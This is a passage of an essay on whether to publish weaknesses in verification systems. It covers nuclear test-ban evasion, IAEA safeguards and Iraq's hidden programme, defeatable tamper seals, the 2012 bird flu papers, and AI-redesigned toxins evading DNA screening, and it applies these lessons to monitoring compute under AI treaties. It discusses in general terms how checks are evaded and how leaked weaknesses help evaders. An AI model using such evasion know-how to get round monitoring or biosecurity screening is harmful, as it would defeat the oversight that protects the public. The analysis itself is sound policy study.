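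By then the negotiators were arguing mainly about how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory each year. President Kennedy wanted eight to ten, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three. Jacobson and Stein write that the evasion theory did more than anything else to dampen American enthusiasm for a ban, and that congressional hearings kept the difficulty of policing underground tests in public view. They seriously doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty even if the two sides had agreed on one.

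The treaty the three powers signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It contained no verification provisions, because each side could detect the prohibited tests from outside the other's territory. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### What Project Vela found

The Berkner panel had also recommended spending heavily on seismology, which was then receiving about $0.7 million a year from the American government. The Defense Department carried out the recommendation through Project Vela, which raised government funding for the field more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. Vela paid for about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States. Their records also helped geologists establish how the Earth's plates move.

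The new data soon showed that the Americans had been too pessimistic. Earlier estimates put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 at 100 a year, but by 1962 seismologists had cut that figure to about 40. In 1959 Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s it was clear the number was about zero.

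Much of that improvement came from a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. In 1958 the experts had relied on whether the ground first moved up or down, which is often impossible to see against background noise. In the early 1960s seismologists realised that they could compare the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that travel through its interior. When the interior waves are equally strong, an explosion produces much weaker surface waves than a shallow earthquake. By the end of the decade, monitors using this method had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody ever built the Geneva network.

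The yield estimates also turned out to be wrong. At the site where the Soviets later did most of their underground testing, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 2.5 kilotons, not the estimated 20. The limit they accepted in 1960 would therefore have been far stricter for them than either side realised, which would have favoured the United States.

None of this refuted Latter's theory, since a muffled explosion still produces a weaker signal. But more sensitive instruments reduce the size of explosion a country can hide, and the practical difficulties were considerable. In 1962 Vela's planners expected that preparing one small muffled test would take a year and cost $3.2 million, even though they did not have to keep it secret. Richards and Zavales concluded in 1996 that the method looked much less effective and feasible than people had thought in 1963.

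Countries finally agreed on a comprehensive ban in 1996. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that no American president has been able to bring such a ban into force.

### Did publication delay the ban?

Publication of the evasion theory does not fully explain the 33 years between the two treaties. The theory came from opponents of a ban, reached Congress during the talks, and rested on a figure that nobody had measured. But monitoring that would have answered many of the doubts was available within a decade, and by then the governments had stopped negotiating seriously about underground tests, apart from a brief attempt in the late 1970s.

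Most of the damage came from American officials knowing about the theory, and they would have known even if nobody had told the Soviets or the public. They would still have hesitated to sign, and would have had to invent another explanation for hesitating. Publicity probably mattered more in Congress, where it gave opponents an argument they could repeat without showing that anyone could evade a ban this way.

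The ban had other obstacles. The dispute over inspections was largely about ordinary earthquakes and would have arisen without Latter's theory. The National Security Archive notes that the military chiefs and weapons laboratories saw testing as a way to keep up with the Soviet Union or stay ahead of it. In 1963 the chiefs made an extensive programme of underground tests a condition of supporting even the limited treaty. Latter's theory may have set the negotiations back by a year or two around 1960, when the two sides were closest to agreement, but it cannot explain three decades of delay.

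The muffling theory does not deserve full credit for making governments build monitoring good enough to support a ban. Richards and Zavales say that the theory and the October 1958 data together led Killian to appoint the Berkner panel. But the panel had already met on 6 and 7 January 1959, almost three months before the date of Latter's report. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* describes the panel's task as improving the Geneva network, after another panel had reassessed the network in the light of the October tests. The money for better monitoring would probably have come anyway. The largest improvements came after 1963, when the United States wanted to know what the Soviets were testing underground, whether or not there was a ban to enforce.

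There is no confirmed case of a country hiding a nuclear test in this way. This is weak evidence that publication did little to help evaders, because a successfully hidden test would not be confirmed. Also, from 1963 to 1996 most countries with nuclear weapons could legally test underground, so they had little reason to hide a test. The main period when the United States and the Soviet Union did have a reason was the suspension of testing from 1958 to 1961. The Soviets prepared a new series of tests in secret during the suspension, but they ended it by openly resuming tests in the atmosphere.

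Proposals to verify AI treaties are now at about the stage the test ban had reached in 1958. Analysts are publishing weaknesses in checks that do not exist yet, and opponents of a treaty will quote them. The test-ban dispute suggests that estimating how much an evader could hide needs as much care as describing the weakness. Killian's plan to disclose the theory together with its uncertainties, and then measure the effect jointly, was the best available in 1959. It failed because the Soviets would not take part, so each government kept the estimate that suited it. Rival states could avoid some of this by agreeing, before anyone reports a weakness, who will test it and how.

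## Nuclear safeguards: confidential methods, and a failure that could not be hidden

The test-ban negotiators argued openly about how a country might cheat, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done most of its work in confidence. It uses checks called safeguards to verify that countries without nuclear weapons are not using civilian uranium and plutonium to make them. Its inspectors measure the material, compare the results with what the country has declared, and leave cameras and seals to monitor it between visits. Iraq passed these checks throughout the 1980s while it built up a large secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

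### What the IAEA keeps confidential

Most safeguards agreements follow a model from the early 1970s. Under it, the IAEA may not "publish or communicate to any State, organization or person" what it learns by carrying out the agreement. But it can give specific findings to its 35-country Board of Governors and to staff who need them. It can publish summaries of the material under safeguards only if the Board decides to and the countries concerned agree. The agency's statute, as quoted in a 2021 IAEA circular on confidentiality and Iran, also forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information".

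Companies worried from the start that foreign inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints older safeguards rules that already required staff to protect such secrets. In the United States, companies can ask the NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear plants, to withhold especially sensitive papers from the IAEA. The NRC then weighs their competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate. Secrecy also guards against proliferation, since the layout of an enrichment plant could help another country build one. Because inspectors enter by agreement, a country that expects leaks will agree to less inspection.

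The IAEA publishes its general rules, including how much plutonium it counts as enough for a bomb, but keeps its arrangements for each plant and some papers on method confidential. In April 2015 McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, listed what outsiders could not see, including the yearly Safeguards Implementation Report. A former IAEA lawyer said the agency's staff had repeatedly proposed releasing that report. The head of a Washington nonproliferation centre recalled seeing an unpublished report on how often the surveillance cameras in one country were out of order. In 1996 the IAEA's Board decided to release most of its papers after two years, but it never published that decision and released very few papers.

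Some of these documents leak. The contents page of the IAEA (2020) report on safeguards in 2019, which appeared on a law blog, lists a section on "areas of difficulty". The same blog posted the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which was marked "for official use only" and which the agency wrote because member countries had asked for clarification. Member governments receive such papers anyway, so a government that planned to cheat could read about the weaknesses of safeguards, at least in outline, while academics who might have suggested fixes could not.

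### What Iraq knew, and what inspectors found

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and put its declared nuclear material under safeguards, and inspectors verified that material. But at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad with hundreds of buildings, they had access to only four places. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American national laboratory PNNL, former IAEA official Rich Hooper recalls that every part of Iraq's weapons programme began at Tuwaitha.

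The limits of inspection were public knowledge, but governments did not change the rules. In June 1981, soon after Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha, an American who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector described these limits to the US Senate. The published version, *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, says that inspectors had to give advance notice and had little authority, which left many opportunities to move material to places they could not visit.

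According to *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998), Iraqi officials thought they could either defeat safeguards or build undeclared copies of the plants that inspectors visited. David Albright, an American analyst, wrote the paper with Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who had defected from the Iraqi programme. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a rushed attempt to make a bomb from safeguarded uranium. It planned to divert the uranium after the routine inspection of November 1990, according to *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Hamza is a doubtful witness, because he later made claims about Iraq's weapons that proved false. But Iraq itself gave details in 1995 of its attempt to recover the uranium.

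The war gave inspectors new powers. According to the Arms Control Association's timeline, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq on 3 April 1991 to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear part. In May its inspectors photographed a site at Tarmiya, which Iraq said had nothing to do with nuclear work. A Manhattan Project veteran studied the photographs in Vienna and recognised the layout of the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. Iraq had revived a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and long since declassified. The published papers probably helped Iraq, and few people were looking for a method they considered obsolete.

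In June Iraqi soldiers fired shots while inspectors were photographing trucks removing equipment. On 7 July Iraq's foreign minister sent the UN an account of his country's "peaceful nuclear programme", which the British Iraq Inquiry later quoted. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Iraq denied any work on weapons until October. That month David Kay, who had led inspection teams in Iraq, told the US Senate that about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers had worked on the nuclear programme.

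Findings from ordinary safeguards would have gone to the Board in confidence. Because the Security Council had ordered these inspections, the reports came out as United Nations documents. Two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay, also described the work in *Physics Today* in 1992.

### Whether a quiet correction would have worked

In autumn 1991 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, enlarged his advisory group on safeguards and asked it to recommend improvements. The group reported in April 1993, and in December the Board endorsed a reform plan called Programme 93+2, which Hooper managed. The name referred to the two years the work was meant to take from 1993, but it took longer. The Additional Protocol requires a country to declare more and gives inspectors access to more places, but joining it is voluntary. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* dates it to 15 May 1997,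 so it took almost six years from the discovery to produce a remedy that countries could sign.

Part of the reform could have happened without publicity. The agency could improve its analysis of open sources and satellite images, and it introduced some measures under powers it already had. Wider access was harder because each country had to grant it, often with its parliament's approval. Neither the 1981 testimony nor years of press speculation about Iraq had persuaded governments to do so. According to a 1992 IAEA article, what little solid information existed had stayed with "national sources". Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that policymakers acted because Iraq had come close to building a bomb despite inspections.

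Unlike the earlier warnings about what a country might do, the 1991 findings were about what one had done. A confidential report with the same evidence might also have moved governments, but it would probably have led to a weaker protocol, because any government that disliked the new inspections could have refused them without explaining why. Even with the facts public, the Board insisted on strict confidentiality for whatever the new access revealed, according to an IAEA record. North Korea and South Africa also influenced the reform, since inspectors there had to work out whether a country's declaration was complete.

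Publicity seems to have done little harm. The model agreement was already public, and anyone who read it could see that inspections centred on declared material. The exposure of Iraq's programme may have taught some governments how far a secret programme could get. Iran and Syria later built undeclared facilities, but neither had brought the protocol into force, so they could use the old gap whether or not they had studied Iraq. By 2024 more than 140 countries had brought the protocol into force. Baker finds no known major failure of inspections under it, though a successful secret programme would not be known.

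The IAEA was too quiet about its later success in Iraq, and this hurt the agency. By the end of the 1990s its inspectors had a consistent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme and had destroyed what remained of it. Jacques Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, wrote in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that these results "remained unpublicised". He thought that in 2002 many policymakers were readier to believe alarming claims on television than dull technical reports to the Security Council. The reports were public, but the agency had done little to get people to read them.

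### Seals that failed in the laboratory

A seal is supposed to show that someone has opened a container, not to prevent it. Roger Johnston spent two decades arguing that most seals cannot do this. He led a team that looked for weaknesses in security equipment at two American national laboratories, first Los Alamos and later Argonne.

Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported that they had defeated all 94 seals they studied, including commercial products and US government designs, quickly and with simple, cheap tools. Price was a poor guide to quality, since each extra dollar added less than a second, on average, to the time needed to defeat a seal. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, said they could defeat all of the hundreds of seals the team had tested by then, including at least 20 in use for nuclear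 purposes.

The 1996 paper gave totals and broad types of seal without saying how to defeat any product. People with "a legitimate interest in physical security" could contact the team for more, so the paper combined a public warning with tiered access. The researchers shared remedies more openly. They thought small, cheap changes would greatly improve most seals, and Johnston (2001) repeated in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* that better seals were possible. The 2005 paper describes a seal that holds a secret code from the start and erases it as soon as anyone opens the container. The team built one with parts costing less than $8.

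These tests do not measure how often a real cheat would succeed. The IAEA also uses cameras and measures the material itself, so a country that opened a seal without leaving signs could still be caught. Johnston and colleagues reply that in treaty monitoring the suspect is a government, which is alone with the equipment most of the time. The best-known breach of IAEA seals happened in December 2002, when North Korea openly removed them and expelled the inspectors.

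Johnston complained mainly that users did not act on what his team told them. He wrote in *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities* (2005) that general warnings rarely led to repairs. Managers wanted a detailed demonstration first, and even then many hesitated because a repair looked like an admission of past negligence. In a letter to *Physics Today*, *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific, viable solutions* (2014), he still saw no evidence that the seals in use offered more than "security theater".

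The IAEA took some of this into account. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) describes an improved adhesive seal that designers developed for the agency with people like Johnston involved from early on. Their early involvement raised the cost and delayed deployment, but it avoided finding weaknesses after the design was final.

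Withholding the details made Johnston's team easier to ignore, but publishing them could have helped thieves. His 2005 paper offers a way to choose. The finder scores a flaw on 18 factors, adds up the points and divides by the maximum of 2,800. For example, a flaw earns points towards publication if the remedy is cheap, if defenders greatly outnumber attackers, or if users think the product is invincible. Above 75 per cent, Johnston recommends publishing everything needed to reproduce the attack. Between 60 and 67 per cent, the finder should publish only a general account, and between 12 and 33 per cent, should tell the defenders privately. A weakness his team had found in civilian satellite positioning scored 1,935 points, or 69 per cent, which supported their earlier decision to publish some of the details.

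Johnston admits that he cannot rigorously defend the weights. For a treaty check, the index also tends to favour keeping flaws private. A flaw scores zero on three of the factors if only one organisation uses the check, everyone knows who the likely cheat is, and no remedy exists. This lowers its score by 500 points, or 18 percentage points. But at the IAEA even a private warning could reach the cheat, because the suspect's government may sit on the Board.

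Keeping quiet about a bad seal can have some value. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2010), Johnston and Warner conceded that a weak check that looks strong may discourage cheating for a while. It also gives inspectors a reason to enter a building, where they may notice something else. But a seal that only looks strong is less likely to deter a government that can practise on the same seals.

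### How rivals can come to trust the same machine

Checking a nuclear warhead is harder than checking a container of uranium, because an inspector who measures the warhead's radiation closely enough to be sure it is real may also learn how it is built. An information barrier is a device meant to prevent this. It takes the secret measurement, compares it with criteria both sides have agreed on, and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

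Johnston and Warner set out three requirements. The device must work reliably, it must not leak secrets, and inspectors must be able to believe its light even if the inspected country built and runs it. They thought engineers could meet the first two requirements but doubted that anyone could meet the third.

Joint design and random selection are the usual answers to the third. Both sides agree on a design, preferably one with few, simple parts, and the host supplies several identical copies. The inspectors choose at random which copy to use and which to take home and dismantle. They examine the spares because the host will not release a device that has measured a real warhead. Johnston and colleagues recommended one version of this, called "choose or keep", for seals.

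Suppose the host supplies ten devices, and the inspectors use one and dismantle two others. If the host has altered *k* of the ten, the chance that the inspectors use an altered device and dismantle only honest ones is

(*k*/10) × ((10 − *k*)/9) × ((9 − *k*)/8).

This never exceeds 17.5 per cent, however many devices the host alters. Dismantling more of the spares lowers it. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise an altered device when they take it apart.

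Britain and Norway began testing this kind of joint work in 2007. Britain could not legally share warhead designs with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. They swapped roles for a 2009 exercise in Norway, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host, British officials playing the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source standing in for the weapon. The two countries also jointly developed an information barrier and reported on the work at the treaty's 2010 review conference. Sharing the barrier's design openly let both sides look for faults in it. But they were allies with nothing to gain from cheating, so the exercise tested procedures much better than it tested resistance to a determined opponent.

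### Access that reassures also exposes

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in the *American Political Science Review* in 2020 that this difficulty explains why arms control is so rare. A country has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but the rival may use that access to learn what to attack in a war. If no level of access is both convincing and safe, the two will not reach an agreement, even when both would prefer one to an arms race.

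Iraq after 1991 is one of their cases. The Security Council had given inspectors almost unlimited access, and Iraq complained for years that some were spying. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission that inspected Iraq's non-nuclear weapons to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The trade-off they describe also helps explain the IAEA's secrecy. Evidence that a check has failed often includes details of the inspected site, so an inspectorate may be unable to publish the failure in full without exposing the host's secrets.

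Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain amount of compute. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, monitors might ask how many chips each cluster had, how heavily it was used and what its network traffic looked like. They could also use the answers to learn how fast the other country could mobilise its compute in an emergency. Governments would restrict access because they feared this, and the remaining doubts would help domestic opponents demand more intrusive checks. Better analysis could worsen the problem, because software that detects violations can also extract secrets from records that look harmless.

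Daley wants experts to test such checks without publishing "an evasion manual". The two sides would agree beforehand which threats to consider. For the most sensitive tests, a vetted or jointly trusted panel would keep the methods confidential and release its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. He concedes that this fails if the governments don't trust the panel. Johnston's experience suggests that the people responsible for a weak check may not act on a conclusion if they can't see the evidence, so the panel would at least need to show the details to whoever had to fix it.

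Baker is more optimistic that concerns about secrecy can be overcome. Nearly all countries accepted inspectors in their civilian nuclear plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. He thinks governments could accept similar risks for AI if engineers first developed ways to inspect chips without revealing what they had computed. He advises starting with a limited system whose powers can grow, because every strong nuclear verification system replaced a weaker one.

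That advice fits what happened after Iraq, but it leaves known gaps open until governments agree to close them. Iraq used such a gap for a decade. Governments may have less time with AI, and chips are harder to track than uranium and plutonium, which are rare and give off radiation. Daley adds that a lasting lead in AI might be so valuable that the leading country would refuse monitoring altogether.

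As a counterpart to the information barrier, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that would run computations on a country's private records and release only the agreed result. Neither government would have to reveal its secrets to the other. Johnston and Warner's third requirement would be harder to meet there than in a warhead detector, because inspectors might be unable to tell whether a chip had been altered, even if they took it away.

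## Biology: the bird flu papers of 2012 and the DNA screening flaw of 2025

The IAEA can restrict access to what it learns because its staff work under secrecy rules and member governments agreed in advance who may see what. Biologists had no such arrangement in late 2011, when the US government asked two journals to leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu. The plan failed within four months. In October 2025 *Science*, one of those journals, published a paper about a flaw in the software that DNA makers use to catch dangerous orders. The paper leaves out some of the data, and a nonprofit decides who may have them.

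The flu papers led officials to make a hurried and unsuccessful attempt at tiered access, but they did not reveal a flaw in a check. DNA screening is much closer to compute verification, because a company has to check customers who may be lying about what they want to make.

### Two papers on bird flu

By the end of 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, though doctors had probably missed some mild cases. The virus rarely spread from person to person, and two laboratories wanted to know whether that could change. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper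 to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that others could misuse. On 30 November it asked *Science* to delete the methods and the specific mutations from Fouchier's paper, according to the news site Bionity. Three weeks later, the government published the board's advice on both papers in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The advice was that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

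The board worried about accidents as well as terrorists, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Publishing the methods could have encouraged more laboratories to make the virus, and any of them might have let it escape. Publishing a chip flaw does not carry this risk, because an honest researcher who repeats the attack on his own server endangers nobody else.

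The advice was not binding. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* quotes a member of Fouchier's team as saying they had "grudgingly agreed" to revise their paper, although they thought the board was wrong.

Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board, based his case on the worst possible outcome. "I don't like to scare people," he said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, "but the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous." On this view, even a small chance of misuse outweighed the papers' scientific benefit, because a pandemic could kill millions of people and nobody could take the information back.

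In National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?* the virologist Vincent Racaniello argued that Fouchier's finding, unlike plans for a nuclear bomb, "doesn't enable anything except more experiments". He also thought unknown scientists with a fresh view often did the best work. That is an objection to both secrecy and tiered access, because a committee that vets applicants will tend to favour people it has heard of.

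Public health officials had a more practical objection. Countries where H5N1 was circulating wanted to know which changes in the virus to look for. Many of them also supplied the samples needed for the research. Fouchier had worked with a strain from Indonesia, which had stopped sharing samples in 2007 because it feared it couldn't afford the resulting vaccines. In 2011 governments agreed a framework to give countries that shared viruses a fairer share of the benefits. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) lists a World Health Organization (WHO) statement of 30 December 2011 warning that the new research could undermine this framework. A country that shared its viruses and was then refused the results would have had good reason to stop sharing them.

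### Nobody could share the missing details

The redaction plan depended on getting the details to the people who needed them. American officials said they were working on a way to do this, and Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, wanted to see a written plan before he agreed to cut the paper.

A plan to share the details only with responsible scientists had to settle who qualified, who would decide, and what would happen if a recipient talked. Flu surveillance involves laboratories and health ministries in dozens of countries, so hundreds of people would have known the details. Export law made the plan harder still, because American and European rules largely exempt openly published research, but details the journals had withheld might have needed a licence each time someone sent them abroad.

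The WHO invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, including both lead researchers, journal editors and officials from countries that had supplied viruses. They concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing parts of them straight away. Keiji Fukuda, who led the WHO's work on health security, told reporters that a system for releasing the details selectively would be very difficult, if not impossible, to set up quickly.

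NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, but asked for further changes, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

NSABB's stated reasons, in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), were that the revised papers did not appear to give anyone an immediate means of doing harm and that knowing the mutations could help surveillance. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, whereas early press reports had made it sound both lethal and contagious. So the board had first recommended redaction partly because it misunderstood how dangerous the virus was.

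It's hard to tell how much the lack of a sharing system influenced the vote. By March the board was in effect choosing between publishing everything and withholding the details from everyone, including the people who might use them to protect the public. Some of the 12 might have preferred tiered access if it had existed. One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and the speakers to produce the result they wanted. (He directs the University of Minnesota centre that publishes CIDRAP's news.)

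In April, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) announced that the government agreed. *Nature*'s editor had already promised to publish as soon as possible, "subject to any outstanding regulatory or legal issues", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Kawaoka's paper came out in May.

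The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science*, because European rules on goods and technology with military uses also covered information about dangerous viruses. The rules exempted basic scientific research, and he thought his work qualified. He first said he would send the paper without a licence, then applied under protest and received one in late April. *Science* published the paper in June.

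Fouchier's employer challenged the export licence requirement in court so that it would not apply to later papers. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court set that judgment aside because Fouchier already had his licence and had nothing more to gain from the case. It did not decide whether a scientific manuscript can be an export. A researcher who wants to report a flaw in a verification chip to someone abroad could face the same question.

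No one is known to have misused either paper. Surveillance laboratories have since watched for the kinds of change the papers described, but the promised benefit has been hard to find. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and others doubt that anyone can predict from a virus's mutations which strain will cause a pandemic.

### Review before the experiment

The American government responded by trying to identify such research earlier. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* dates the government's first policy for reviewing federally funded research of this kind to 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting. An agency that reviews a project before it starts can change the experiment or refuse to pay for it. By the time a journal is reviewing a finished manuscript, the editors, the reviewers and often a conference audience know the result. Fouchier had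 described his result at a meeting in Malta in September 2011.

In 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to replace it, a deadline they missed. None of these policies created a way to give withheld results to people who need them, so officials who wanted to redact a paper would face the same difficulty as in 2012.

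### The flaw in DNA screening

Biologists who want a particular stretch of DNA usually order it online. The company that makes it checks the customer's identity and uses software to screen the sequence for dangerous genes, such as those for toxins or parts of viruses. The largest makers have done this since about 2010 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 members in ten countries. In compute verification terms, the DNA maker is the verifier and the customer is the prover.

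Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in October 2023 when they found that protein sequences redesigned with AI could pass this screening. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz says they first tested the idea with two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whose software missed thousands of redesigned versions of one toxin. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, gives the number of companies as four.

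Horvitz's team told the companies first, then a few trusted contacts, including White House officials. One official read the draft at the workshop and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Another called the flaw the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, borrowing the software term for a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix. The team therefore modelled its response on how CERT/CC and similar centres handle software flaws.

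Wittmann says the major screening tools had a patch within a week or two. The patch dealt only with the toxin in the first test, so the team then tested similar fixes on 62 toxins and ten viral proteins to see whether they would work more generally. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with the companies. In about July 2024, once the researchers were satisfied, they told the whole consortium about the flaw and where to get the updated software. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium's board, says members were grateful to get a fix along with the news.

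The public learned about the flaw that December from a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. The full paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), followed in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The flaw stayed secret for about 14 months between its discovery and the preprint. Arguments about how much to publish caused most of the delay between the preprint and the full paper.

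### What the repair achieved

The researchers generated about 76,000 redesigned versions of the 72 proteins and ran them through the screening tools before and after the repair. *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool at first flagged about 23 per cent of the versions, and that in some tests no version of one toxin was detected. After the repair, the tools flagged 72 per cent on average.

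The preprint gives a much higher figure, 97 per cent, but only for the variants that computer models rated most likely to keep working like the original protein. These matter most, since a toxin that no longer works is harmless and a DNA maker does not want to hold up harmless orders. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reported that the repaired tools missed about 3 per cent of the variants, but that figure also applies only to this more dangerous group.

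No one knows how many of the versions would be toxic, because the team never made any of them. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that laboratory tests would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes* that turning a sequence into a usable quantity of toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money.

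Diggans said that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and that the number of people attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". This is reassuring, though Twist could not have referred any orders that its screening missed because of the flaw.

Even an imperfect screen can deter someone who does not know which sequences will pass. Suppose he places five orders, each equally likely to be flagged. If the tool flags 23 per cent, the chance that all five go unnoticed is about 27 per cent. If it flags 72 per cent, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. This assumes that he is guessing. A published list of the redesigned sequences that passed would remove much of the guesswork, and the researchers treated those results as especially sensitive.

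Some specialists doubt that the repair will last. Adam Clore of Integrated DNA Technologies, a co-author of the paper, says the industry is in "something of an arms race", according to HotHardware's *Researchers Warn AI Can Design Zero-Day Biology Threats With Deadly Toxins*. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, thinks society will eventually have to give up on DNA screening as a choke point and should start looking for other defences. Diggans would like the study repeated every six months, because the AI tools it used were already two years old when the paper came out.

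The software is also only part of the check. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a history from June 2026, describes a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies filled disguised orders connected with a dangerous virus. The consortium, which had 12 members among the companies tested, called the study misleading. It said its members had screened correctly and had known that the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories. The test was received much more coldly than Microsoft's finding, perhaps because it questioned the companies' conduct, while Microsoft had found a gap that software could close.

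Some DNA makers don't screen orders at all, so patching the screening software has no effect on them. In 2024 the US government published a framework that would have restricted federal research money to suppliers that screen, but by October 2025 officials were rewriting it. NIST has run monthly tests of screening tools since August 2025. An open letter in GEN, a biotechnology magazine, asks American lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. If someone discovered another flaw, companies with records could run old orders through the repaired software.

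### Deciding who sees the data

The patch took a week or two, but deciding what to publish took 18 months to two years. The researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and technical experts. Some told them never to share such information because misuse could be catastrophic, while others said that nobody could build defences without it.

The team left sensitive details out of the manuscript it first sent to *Science*. The journal rejected it as too vague for others to reproduce, according to The Tech, and the reviewers asked for some of the missing material. In January 2025, people who had seen many papers warning about AI and biology told co-author Tessa Alexanian, of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), that this one was more convincing because it contained measurements. The *Science* version restored a lot of information that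 the preprint had left out.

To decide what to hold back, the authors asked of each item how much easier it would make an attacker's work, given what was already public. They put three kinds of material under restriction:

- the redesigned protein sequences
- the same sequences, together with whether the screening tools had flagged them
- the software that produced them

Anyone who wants this material applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to share the material. Alexanian says the process should admit most people from a recognisable institution who have a reason for asking, and people without an affiliation can explain why they lack one. IBBIS tells unsuccessful applicants why it refused them and lets them reply. These provisions partly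 address Racaniello's worry about unknown scientists, though such scientists still have to persuade the committee.

The arrangement allows IBBIS to release the material if the risk falls, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely. Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally accepted tiered access as a way to handle dangerous information.

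Neither IBBIS nor Microsoft appears to have published how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has refused, or how long a decision takes. Without those figures it is hard to tell whether the system works. A low number of requests could mean that few researchers need the data or that the forms discourage them from applying. It would be even harder to show that the system keeps material from the wrong people, since a recipient who broke the agreement would try to hide it.

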